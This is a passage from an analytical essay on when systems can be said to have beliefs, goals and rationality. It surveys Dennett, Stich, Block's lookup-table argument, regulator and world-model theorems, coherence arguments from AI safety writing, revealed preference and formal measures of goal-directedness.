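### Understanding people who make mistakes

Stich's main objection is to the third step. According to Dennett, when someone does something unexpected, we first suppose that they lacked some information or wanted something else, and only later question their rationality. Stich describes buying lemonade from a neighbour's boy, who gives him two cents too little change. Stich's first thought is that the boy isn't yet very good at sums, not that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is a cheat. We can just as easily understand an astronaut who sees an asteroid through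 the window but forgets to allow for its gravity when setting the controls.

Stich thinks that we interpret people by comparing them with ourselves, not with an ideal. He gives two examples. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop an operation that ends in an explosion. His data logically implied that it was dangerous, but nobody could have known this, because the theorem needed to derive it wasn't proved until six months later. Otto has memorised the instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashes. He is paying attention and sees it flash, but he stays, and says that evacuating just never occurred to him. A perfectly rational agent would have avoided both failures. Yet we understand Oscar easily, while Otto baffles us and we look for a hidden motive, because we can't imagine making his mistake.

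If Stich is right, being easy to interpret is a sign of being like us, so in Russell and Norvig's table it belongs under acting like humans rather than acting rationally. A system that shared our usual mistakes could be easier to interpret than a very rational one with strange concerns.

Dennett also argued that evolution gives reason to expect rationality, since creatures with mostly false beliefs would not survive. Stich replied that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which needn't be true. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids every food resembling the one it ate will have many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but it may live longer.

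The philosopher Christopher Cherniak proposed a weaker requirement in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). To have beliefs and desires, an agent must make some, but not necessarily all, of the inferences that are appropriate to them, and take some of the appropriate actions. No real agent could make all the appropriate inferences. Checking a hundred independent beliefs for consistency by trying every combination of true and false would take about 40 trillion years on a computer that tested a billion combinations a second. Cherniak's requirement allows for the forgetful astronaut, who still draws most of the conclusions needed to fly the spacecraft, but it excludes a creature whose actions have no connection with its supposed beliefs.

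Dennett had argued in 1971 that no level of rationality below perfection could be the right one. Choosing a lower level would be like adding an "Official Tolerance Rule" to chess, which would make a game legal if it had no more than a certain number of illegal moves. If a group of weak players makes three unnoticed illegal moves per game, they are still breaking the rules of chess rather than following the rules of a different game.

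This argument gives good reason to keep perfect rationality as the standard for identifying mistakes, but little reason to require that believers meet it, because weak chess players are still playing chess. Cherniak's requirement is about what it takes to count as a believer at all, and it can be vague and still be useful.

In a later reply to Stich, Dennett asked what exactly the boy at the lemonade stand believes. Suppose the lemonade costs 12 cents and the boy gives 11 cents change from a quarter. When the customer points this out, the boy will be surprised and hand over two more cents, because he thought the change was right and wants to be fair. The intentional stance explains this, but it doesn't settle whether he believed that 25 minus 12 is 11, or that the coins in his hand came to 13 cents, or neither. To explain the slip, we need to know how he does sums, which means taking the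 design stance. Dennett thinks that in some cases of confusion or self-deception there is no fact about exactly which beliefs a person has.

This may be true of the slip itself, but we can still interpret the boy while he is making it. By this point, Dennett's position is fairly close to Cherniak's. The boy has to be rational enough for most of what he does to make sense, and the rest needs another kind of explanation.

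### Newell's level and Dennett's stance

Near the end of his address, Newell compared his theory with Dennett's. He had little doubt that both were trying to characterise "exactly the same class of systems", and thought that rationality had the same central role in both theories. He also noted that Dennett wrote about intentions where Newell wrote about knowledge, and that Dennett had not worked out in detail how the intentional stance relates to the processes below it.

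Newell and Dennett disagreed mainly over whether the knowledge level depends on the observer, as Newell took Dennett to hold. Newell argued that we can describe any object by its mass and ignore its appearance, so whether to use that kind of abstraction is up to the observer. But if only some systems have a knowledge level, then having one is a fact about those systems.

Newell was commenting on Dennett's work up to 1978. In *True Believers*, Dennett wrote that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance, but that its success or failure is "perfectly objective". This is close to Newell's argument, and the stockbroker example makes the same point. Yet Dennett's position was still unclear. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his 1987 summary of an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, "there are no such things as beliefs, desires, or other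 intentional phenomena". Young and West (2018), in *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level*, find him unwilling to commit fully and prefer Newell's realism, although they think the reality of the knowledge level depends on context.

The two theories still differ over what must be inside an agent. Newell thought it had to be a symbol system. Dennett thought people would probably turn out to have something like one, but that this didn't follow from their having beliefs. Stich recounts Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, that act like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely match Mary's, while Sally's program produces the same actions by a different method. Dennett ascribes Mary's beliefs to both robots.

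### The thermostat

A thermostat turns on the boiler when a room is too cold. We can correctly predict its behaviour by saying that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer. Dennett accepts this, but thinks that such a belief has very little content. The same device, connected to different equipment, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about its workings makes its belief a belief about heat.

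Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets a camera to spot shivering people, and enough geography to conclude that if it is in Winnipeg in December, it is probably somewhere cold. It can also choose fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, there are fewer other jobs the device could do without being rebuilt, and it makes more sense to say that its beliefs are about the temperature of its room. Dennett sees no point in this series at which real belief begins, though a person is much further along it than a thermostat.

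The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who largely agrees with Dennett, thinks that the ordinary thermostat should not be on the scale at all. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) proposes a unity condition, which allows us to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if doing so groups together episodes that no simpler description would. Suppose that a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One stimulus and one movement cover everything it does, so we have no reason to add that it wants food. An animal that gets food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, meets the condition because its actions are united by being likely to get it food.

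The mouse could pass this test, and Dennett's improved thermostat might. The ordinary thermostat fails because one rule about temperature and a switch covers all its behaviour. This test is a better criterion than the observer's convenience, since whether a single simple rule covers a system's behaviour doesn't depend on who is watching. It also fits the reason for excluding the lectern.

Bennett points out that Dennett sometimes relies on the same idea without making it part of his theory. He quotes Dennett as saying that confirming a "much too simple mechanical explanation" counts against an account in terms of beliefs and desires. An observer who had been treating a creature as a rational agent would then have to stop, even though the creature's behaviour had not changed.

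## Block and others: the internal process decides

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block gave a general argument for conclusions like Bennett's. Block's thesis, psychologism, is that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even though only one of them is intelligent. Block used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, so the argument applies to rational agency too.

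Block strengthened the behaviourist view of intelligence before trying to refute it. The Turing test relies on a human judge, and people are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and "everybody", and his own secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore dropped the judge and granted that behaviourists could define a sensible reply. He then defined intelligence on their behalf as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. A paralysed person still has this capacity, and so does someone pretending to be stupid.

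Block set out to describe a machine that behaves exactly as if it were intelligent but isn't. He needed such an example because the usual objections to behaviourism don't refute behaviourism about intelligence. An actor can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent.

### A machine that looks up its replies

1. English has a finite number of words, and people can type only so much in an hour. The number of possible hour-long typed conversations is therefore finite.
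2. A very large team of programmers picks out every conversation in which one party's remarks are sensible throughout. To keep the replies in character, they might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. They record these conversations on tape. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.
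4. The machine can reply sensibly to anything anyone types for an hour, so it has the capacity that was supposed to be intelligence.
5. All it does is search a list. Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster".
6. The capacity is therefore not sufficient for intelligence, and what happens inside matters.

The argument also applies to movement. Suppose a robot mouse sees through a camera with a ten-by-ten grid of dots, each black or white. It can receive about 10^30 pictures, so the number of picture sequences in an hour is enormous but finite, and programmers could in principle list a good movement for each. The robot would follow the cheese when someone moved the cheese, and would go round a blocked corridor. Newell's observer could predict its movements by attributing knowledge and goals to it, and it would score as well on Russell's measure as the mouse it copied.

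Psychologism doesn't require an intelligent system to work as people do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose minds turn out to work on quite different engineering principles. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He rules out at least one kind of internal process as a basis for intelligence, without claiming that only one kind will do.

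### How big the table would be

Block used George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, and made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 of these sensible sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations. A more compact version of the machine stores a branching tree with a single reply to each thing the questioner might say at each point, so only the questioner's possible remarks add branches.

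| Questioner's remarks | Strings of meaningful sentences | Replies in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^30 | 10^15 |
| 2 | 10^60 | 10^30 |
| 6 | 10^180 | 10^90 |
| 50 | 10^1500 | 10^750 |

At 100 bytes a reply, a tree for one remark would fill 100,000 one-terabyte drives, which is feasible. A tree for two remarks would fill 10^20 of them. By the sixth remark, the replies would outnumber the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

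Block replies to this objection that he only needs the machine to be logically possible. Behaviourists were defining intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. He adds that real people get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a much smaller table with some of Weizenbaum's tricks might do as well as most of them.

The first answer succeeds against a behavioural definition of intelligence, but it gives little reason to worry to an observer who judges a system by its behaviour. Nobody will ever meet a lookup table that can converse sensibly for an hour about anything, so a varied, sensible conversation of that length is very good evidence of a more efficient process. But this makes behaviour a sign of the right kind of process, whereas the behavioural criterion treats behaviour as all there is to intelligence.

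Dennett suggested defining intelligence so that a system qualifies only if it replies sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Newell and Simon had already described avoiding this explosion as the task of intelligence. Block points out that Dennett's condition concerns internal processing, so anyone who adopts it has accepted psychologism. The condition is also ambiguous, since a lookup table might pass a short test if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, but people might fail if they have to avoid it altogether.

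### Whose intelligence is it?

When Block's machine makes a clever pun, it is repeating one that a programmer thought of and put on the tape. Critics object that any machine's intelligence could likewise be credited to the intelligent people who built it. Block disagrees, because a machine given general methods for learning and solving problems would come up with answers its engineers had never considered, and the intelligence would be its own.

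Block compares his machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with white against one and black against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board, so his brilliant play is no evidence of his own ability.

In a footnote, however, Block says that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tapes had come about by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. So his objection is that the processing is too simple. He says intelligence needs a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem-solving, but admits that he can't say much more about it. His counterexample doesn't need a full theory of this richness, but less extreme cases are harder to judge without one. For example, Block also thinks that a computer which predicted your every word by calculating the paths of all the particles in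 your body would not be thinking. That is much less obvious, since the calculation would have to track everything that happens in your brain, and Block concedes that his argument is incomplete.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues instead that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. This argument requires a flaw in what the machine would say. Its ignorance of recent events might be one, but Block replies that the programmers could make it imitate an intelligent castaway who has heard no news for twenty-five years. By changing the tape, they can correct any flaw that would show up within the hour.

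### Conversations without a time limit

The machine runs out of replies after an hour. The programmers can make a longer tape for a longer test, but every finite tape is too short for some conversations. A defender of the behavioural criterion might therefore require the capacity to continue a conversation indefinitely.

Block replies that people don't have this capacity either, because they die. The natural response is that death, boredom and limited memory affect only performance, and that human competence in conversation has no limit. Block accepts that this may be true, but the claim requires distinguishing the mechanism for language from those for memory and motivation, and a strict behaviourist can't appeal to such mechanisms.

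Newell's remark that knowledge written out as a table would have to be infinite does not show that Block's machine lacks a capable agent's knowledge, because the two tables contain different things. Newell's covers everything the agent might work out, while Block's lists only replies to what someone can type in an hour, which is finite however much the speaker knows. Newell also allowed that agents with finite knowledge are possible. He thought they would be extraordinarily limited, but Block's machine has no limitation that would show during the test.

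Newell's better point is that an agent has to generate the relevant part of its knowledge when it needs it, and that a simple procedure will generate only uninteresting knowledge. This distinguishes a chess player from a tape, but only by describing how the player arrives at a move, which supports Block's view that the internal process decides whether a system is intelligent. Under Newell's test, an ascription is correct if the system behaves as if it were true, and Block's machine passes that test for an hour.

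### Does good control require a model?

Even if very different processes can produce the same behaviour, perhaps successful behaviour still guarantees some internal structure. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove a result of this kind in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They thought it showed that the brain, to the extent that it succeeds in keeping its owner alive, must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

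In their theory, the state of a system, S, and the action of a regulator, R, together determine an outcome, Z. A regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of Z as small as possible. Entropy is the measure of uncertainty in bits that Oaksford and Chater also used. For example, suppose it is 0 or 10 degrees outside, and a heater can add 0, 10 or 20 degrees. A regulator that adds 20 on cold days and 10 on mild days always keeps the house at 20 degrees, so the entropy of the house's temperature is zero.

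Now suppose that the regulator sometimes adds 20 and sometimes 10 on cold days, so that the outcome varies. It could always reduce the entropy by shifting its choices towards whichever outcome was already more common. The best regulator therefore produces only one outcome for each state of the system. If two actions give that same outcome, switching between them is a needless complication. So in the simplest of the best regulators, the action is a function of the state:

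R = h(S)

Conant and Ashby call this function a model, but they proved less than the word suggests. If the house is so well insulated that the weather makes no difference, the best regulator can leave the heater on one setting all year, and this still counts as a model of the weather. The measure of success also doesn't depend on which temperature the house stays at. Adding 10 degrees on cold days and none on mild ones keeps it at a steady 10 degrees, which is just as good by this standard.

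*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* adds that the original proof gives the regulator perfect information about the system, so the regulator has nothing to reconstruct. The essay proposes conditions under which a regulator must store a model. For example, a courier might see a map in the morning, have to hand it back, and learn only later which address to visit. If the courier must keep notes as short as possible and the possible addresses are varied enough, the best notes contain everything on the map that might matter and nothing else. In the general case, the regulator has to store how probable each state of the system is, given the evidence. This is a real model, but the essay's proof depends on a need to minimize storage, and Block's machine has as much tape as it needs.

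In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from what it senses. This result is closer to Dennett's view. They accept that the observer imposes this model of the agent from outside and that the model may be trivial.

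### Reading a world model from a policy

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) have a much stronger result in *General agents contain world models*. They define a world model as an approximation of the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Other researchers use the term for many different things, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) still calls its meaning ambiguous. Brooks had argued that intelligent behaviour needs no such model, because an agent can always observe the world directly.

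The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probabilities don't change, the agent can see which state it is in, and it has at least two actions.
- Someone gives the agent a goal, and its policy determines its next action from that goal and what has happened so far, without randomness.
- A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen eventually, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of steps in the longest sequence.
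- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The number δ is its failure rate.

If p is the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state, anyone who can query the policy can calculate an estimate p̂ that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method is to offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot is in a room with a lever that releases a pellet 30 per cent of the time. We give it the goal of either turning left first and then getting at most k pellets from ten presses, or turning right first and then getting more than k. Its first turn shows which outcome it considers more likely. For k = 2, the chance of at most two pellets is 38 per cent, so it should turn right. For k = 3, the chance of at most three is 65 per cent, so it should turn left. The robot switches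 at k = 3, and we estimate p, the lever's probability of releasing a pellet, as 3/10 without anyone pressing the lever.

A less reliable robot may switch at the wrong place. With a failure rate of 0.4, it could already turn left at k = 2, because a 38 per cent chance is more than 0.6 times the 62 per cent chance on the other side. We would then estimate p as 0.2. Testing with more presses reduces the error. Ten presses make a goal of depth 21, and 100 make one of depth 201. For p = 0.3, the theorem limits the error to:

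| Depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

An agent that does only a tenth as well as possible on very long tasks must still contain much information about its world, but it may know little about rare events. If the lever pays once in a thousand presses, the limit on the error at depth 201 is about three times that probability, even for a perfect agent.

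Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but the method's average error was low and fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. But the researchers also proved that no method can recover anything about the probabilities from agents that care only about the next state.

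*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, if their failure rate is below one half, and to agents that can't fully observe their surroundings. The second extension applies to goals about the real state of the world, which an agent may achieve without noticing. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the world behind its observations. The proof also allows the agent unlimited time, and Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if the agent were penalised for slowness.

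### What the world-model theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. This matters for Block's argument because the theorem doesn't distinguish a lookup table from a robot that reasons about levers. A table that lists a good first move, and every later move, for each goal up to depth 201 satisfies the theorem's assumptions, so we could extract the lever's probability from it just as we could from the robot. Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent must have *learned* a world model, but a table that came about by Block's cosmic accident would contain the same information without any learning.

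The method also starts from goals that we give the agent. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model, and Richens and colleagues derive a model from a policy and a goal. We can't give a mouse a goal about ten lever presses and be sure that it has adopted it, so an observer who knows neither the mouse's goals nor its beliefs can't start with this method.

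### Which part is the goal?

Realists about goals think that what a system wants is a fact about its insides. For Fodor, a mouse wants cheese only if something in its head represents getting cheese and combines with the mouse's beliefs to cause its actions. He thought such representations had parts and a grammar, like sentences. Block's robot mouse fails this requirement because it has only a list of pictures and movements.

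The philosopher Fred Dretske required less internal structure but put more weight on the animal's learning history. On his account, a desire is an internal state that makes some result rewarding, so that the animal learns to repeat whatever brought it about. A belief is a state that came to control movement, through learning, because of what it indicates about the surroundings. A moth that dives by inherited reflex when it hears a bat isn't acting for reasons in this sense, because the reflex evolved and wasn't learned. Block's machine isn't either, because programmers made its connections. The account explains why the makers' intelligence doesn't count as the machine's, but it also means that even a complete description of an animal's brain today may not be enough to determine what the animal wants.

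Suppose we open up a robot that runs to arm 7 of a maze and find a memory cell containing the number 7. When we change the number to 3, the robot runs to arm 3. The cell helps control the robot's behaviour, but it could hold a goal (get to arm 7) or a belief (the cheese is in arm 7). We can move the cheese to another arm while the robot watches and see whether the number changes. If it does, the cell probably holds a belief, or else a temporary goal that serves a further goal of getting cheese. We have to look elsewhere for that further goal, and we may find no cell for it, only a program that updates the number whenever the robot sees cheese.

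In an example from Dennett, a chess programmer complained that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was accurate and helped predict the program's play, but no line of its code stated that aim. The tendency came from many other rules working together. Fodor could reply that the program doesn't really have that goal. This keeps the requirement that a goal have its own representation, but then many of the goals we ascribe to people may not be real either, because nobody has shown that each is represented separately in the brain.

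Looking inside a system gives an observer evidence that behaviour can't. It can expose a lookup table, and it allows experiments such as rewriting a memory cell. But to decide that the cell holds a goal, we still have to ask what the system would do if the cell's contents changed, so a realist needs evidence about behaviour too. Even reading the contents can be difficult. Researchers who look for world models in neural networks often train a second program, called a probe, to decode the network's internal activity. Richens and colleagues point out that it can then be unclear whether the model is in the network, the probe or both. The same doubt arises when researchers use probes to look for goals in language models.

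## Whether every behaviour counts as rational

The behavioural criterion counts every behaviour as rational if observers may ascribe any goal to a system. It needs a rule about which goals they may ascribe, or about when ascribing a goal is worth the effort.

### A utility function for a twitching robot

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah imagined a robot that does nothing but twitch. It isn't trying to twitch as often as possible, and it does nothing to protect its power supply. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe that turns this robot, or anything else, into a perfect maximiser of expected utility. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let a be the next action. Then define

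U(h, a) = 1 if the system's policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The robot gets 1 at every step, so after 1,000 steps it has 1,000, the highest possible total. Any policy that departs from the robot's during those steps gets less. Rewards assigned in the same way would also give the highest possible total to a mouse that starves beside a piece of cheese.

A simpler way to make any behaviour count as rational is to give every outcome the same utility, so that no action is better than any other. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that Russell discussed this in 1998, in early work on inverse reinforcement learning. Newell had already warned of the danger in a footnote to his 1980 address, where he wrote that positing preferences over all actions "abandons the enterprise".

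These recipes don't conflict with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, even though the theorem sets conditions that people can fail to meet. Most of those conditions concern gambles. An observer who sees only what a system did, in a world without chance, can check only that its preferences don't run in a circle. The observer can always satisfy that condition by ranking whatever happened above every alternative.

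Even a choice that looks circular may be rational. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has spent money to end up where they started. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, remarks that the airline hasn't tricked this traveller, who may have wanted a few days in Paris. The robot could have similar but more specific preferences, and value each twitch for its place in a long sequence of events.

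Shah was criticising the argument that a very intelligent machine would have coherent preferences, that anything with coherent preferences maximises expected utility, and that the machine would therefore pursue goals dangerously. The last step fails if a robot that only twitches also maximises expected utility. Both sides of the later dispute accept this much. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, a summary that Grace wrote and Shah approved, grants that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence.

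### Does the robot's utility function explain anything?

One reply is that the robot's utility function exists but is useless, because an observer must already know what the robot does in every situation to write it down. A very short program can predict the robot by printing "twitch" over and over. A much longer program could simulate the world, work out the consequences of every movement the robot could make, and pick the one with the highest utility, but that is always the twitch, so the longer program predicts no better. On this view, behaviour is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat the system as a maximiser.

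This is close to Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern, and it also depends on who is predicting. People who know nothing about computers may best predict what their laptop will do by supposing that it wants things.

Grace instead replies that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, and that coherence could still make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. She also argues that behaviour can look coherent when the system producing it is not. In her example, two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple are enjoying each other's company, while the other couple are stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are parked for now, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over.

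A software assistant might be in the second couple's position. Suppose it buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by switching to an evening-only membership. It is now paying $6 for less than it had at $5. An observer could say that it wanted this sequence of purchases. But if it prefers keeping money to wasting it, and was weighing its preferences inconsistently, then the assistant or its makers have a reason to change how it chooses, which would change its behaviour.

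Richard Ngo, commenting on Grace's essay, objected that she hadn't explained what an internal preference is. Grace's only suggestion, in a footnote, is that it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. That defines preferences by behaviour again, so Shah's recipe applies to internal preferences too. Ngo compared expected utility to health points in a game, where a character dies when their points run out. Health points are clearly related to health, and someone could prove theorems about them, but they wouldn't help anyone design an artificial liver.

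The example of the parked cars doesn't refute this objection. It is convincing because we already understand the wishes of the two people in each car, but nobody has shown what would correspond to those two people inside a robot. Shah thought he and Grace disagreed less than it seemed. He accepted that if a system already cares about fairly simple things, coherence arguments bear on how it should pursue them. He denied only that being intelligent proves that a system cares about anything.

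### What shoppers reveal

Economists have a more practical remedy, which is to restrict what preferences can be about. In their standard theory, a shopper cares only about what ends up in the basket, not about reaching towards a particular shelf on a particular day, and would always rather have more of each good. If someone buys one basket when they could have afforded another, they reveal that they like the first at least as much as the second, which economists call revealed preference.

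Suppose that a shopper with 6 to spend makes these two purchases:

| Price of A | Price of B | Bought | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Three of A | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | Three of B | 3 |

On the first day, one A and four Bs would also have cost 6. The shopper took three As instead, so must like them at least as much. But one A and four Bs is better than three Bs, because it contains more of both goods, so the shopper must prefer three As to three Bs. On the second day, the shopper bought three Bs but could have bought four As and one B. The same reasoning shows a preference for three Bs over three As. No utility function that rises with the amount of each good can fit both purchases.

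With more purchases, the contradiction can involve a longer chain of baskets. Each basket in the chain was bought when the next was affordable, and the last was bought when the first would have cost less than the shopper spent. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that any finite list of prices and purchases either contains such a chain or fits some utility function that rises with the amount of every good. In this setting, the claim that someone is maximising utility excludes some behaviour, and an observer can check it with arithmetic. Economists have run such tests on many shoppers and, more recently, on chatbots.

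Passing such a test means little unless an irrational shopper would probably have failed it. Suppose a shopper picks a basket at random each day, with every basket that costs exactly 6 equally likely. The two purchases conflict only if the first basket contains more than two As and the second contains more than two Bs. Each has a one in three chance, so this shopper fails only one time in nine. With ten random purchases at each pair of prices, the chance of failing rises to about 97 per cent. But if prices stay the same and only the budget grows, a shopper who always spends everything can't fail.

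A simple machine can also pass any number of these tests. If it always spends half its money on each of two goods, A and B, its choices will always be consistent, because they maximise the amount of A multiplied by the amount of B. Afriat's theorem distinguishes consistent choices from inconsistent ones, but it doesn't show whether a shopper or a machine like this one made them.

Whether choices are inconsistent also depends on how we describe the options, as the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued. Suppose a dinner guest takes nothing from a bowl with one apple, but takes an apple when the bowl has two. The guest seems to prefer nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second. But a polite guest doesn't take the last apple, and the contradiction disappears once we distinguish "the last apple" from "an apple". Sen concluded that we can't call choices inconsistent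 without considering something besides the choices, such as the chooser's aims or values.

The shopper in the table might have a similar excuse. They bought the more expensive good both times, perhaps because they were choosing presents and wanted them to be expensive. If the shopper can care about price itself, the two purchases don't conflict. Taken far enough, this defence makes every choice consistent, because no two choices happen at the same moment or between exactly the same options. With shoppers, we have good reason to stop well before that point, because we know roughly what people want from groceries, but we know much less about which differences matter to a slime mould or an unfamiliar machine.

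### Agents and devices

Another remedy is to compare the goal hypothesis with a rival. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes an observer who can predict a system in two ways. The observer can treat it as a device and predict its outputs directly from its inputs, or treat it as an agent, suppose that it has some goal, and predict whatever would achieve that goal. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each description is, given what the system did.

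A falling stone is better described as a device, since Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and a desire to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". The neural network that picked moves for the Go program AlphaGo is better described as an agent. A mechanical description of it is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The network could play well by reacting to the board without searching ahead, so in this framework a system can count as an agent even if it never plans.

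Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their device hypothesis covers systems that react only to the square in front of them and to their own last move. With six kinds of square and four possible last moves, there are 24 situations. In each situation, the observer starts by giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4, then updates these probabilities as the triangle moves. If the triangle has gone left all three times it was in a certain situation, the observer gives a probability of 4/7 to it going left the next time.

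The agent hypothesis covers systems whose goal is to reach one of the four balloons. The observer doesn't know how often the triangle makes mistakes, so they average over every error rate from 0 to 1. Suppose the triangle makes twenty moves, and each is the only best move towards the red balloon. If red is the goal, averaging over error rates gives these moves a probability of 1/21. Red has a one in four chance of being the goal, so the agent hypothesis gives the run a probability of at least 1/84. If each move were chosen at random, the run would have a probability of about one in a trillion.

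Each score below is a hypothesis's negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the triangle's actual moves under that hypothesis. Lower is better, and a difference of one point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The observer starts with even odds.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
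| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Moving at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

The triangle that took a roundabout route to the balloon counts as an agent even though it wasted thirty steps, because the balloon was hard to reach and a system that only reacted to its surroundings would probably have failed. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" explains everything the wall-turning triangle does, although an onlooker might say it wants to avoid walls.

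These results depend a good deal on which hypotheses Orseau and colleagues allowed. All four goals were balloons, so the agent hypothesis never included the goal of avoiding walls or running in circles. The random triangle made 100 moves, and giving each direction a probability of one quarter would have predicted them with a score of 138.63, which is better than the score of either hypothesis. The odds favour the device hypothesis only because the agent hypothesis predicted the moves even worse, and the method cannot reject both.

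In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, changed course before reaching it and went to the green one. The device hypothesis scored 64.49 and an agent with a single fixed goal scored 92.14, which makes the device about a trillion times more probable. But when Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent hypothesis scored 30.30 on the same moves, which makes the agent about 700 trillion times more probable than the device.

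### When devices can contain planners

Including every device that a computer could simulate would make the method less arbitrary, but Orseau and colleagues explain that it would also blur the contrast between agents and devices. Each extra bit in a device's description would halve its weight, as in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Some of these devices are programs that contain a planner and a goal, and they do exactly what the agent does. Describing an agent as a device therefore never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits, enough to specify the planner. If that number is c, the odds in favour of an agent can't rise above 2^c to 1, however long the system behaves sensibly.

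Shah's recipe also makes the contrast between agents and devices less clear. An observer who allows every describable goal can call any device an agent by giving it the goal of doing whatever that device does. Describing this goal takes only slightly longer than describing the device.

Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for computing time as well as length, since planning is slow. But the agent hypothesis is not penalised for the time its planning takes, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose counting the length of an agent's goal twice. This may well give sensible results, but there is no independent reason to choose the number two, and another number would move the border between agents and devices.

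### Measuring how well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that the system pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or right end, each equally likely. It gets 1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it. It goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The observer needs to predict what a mouse with this goal would do without assuming that it never makes mistakes, and so considers a whole family of policies:

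π_β(d | s) is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of d in situation s)

The number β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. When β is 0, it moves at random, and as β grows, it becomes ever more likely to take the better option. Each policy in the family is the most random one that gets its particular amount of cheese, so the observer assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its rate of success. The score, called maximum-entropy goal-directedness, is

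MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

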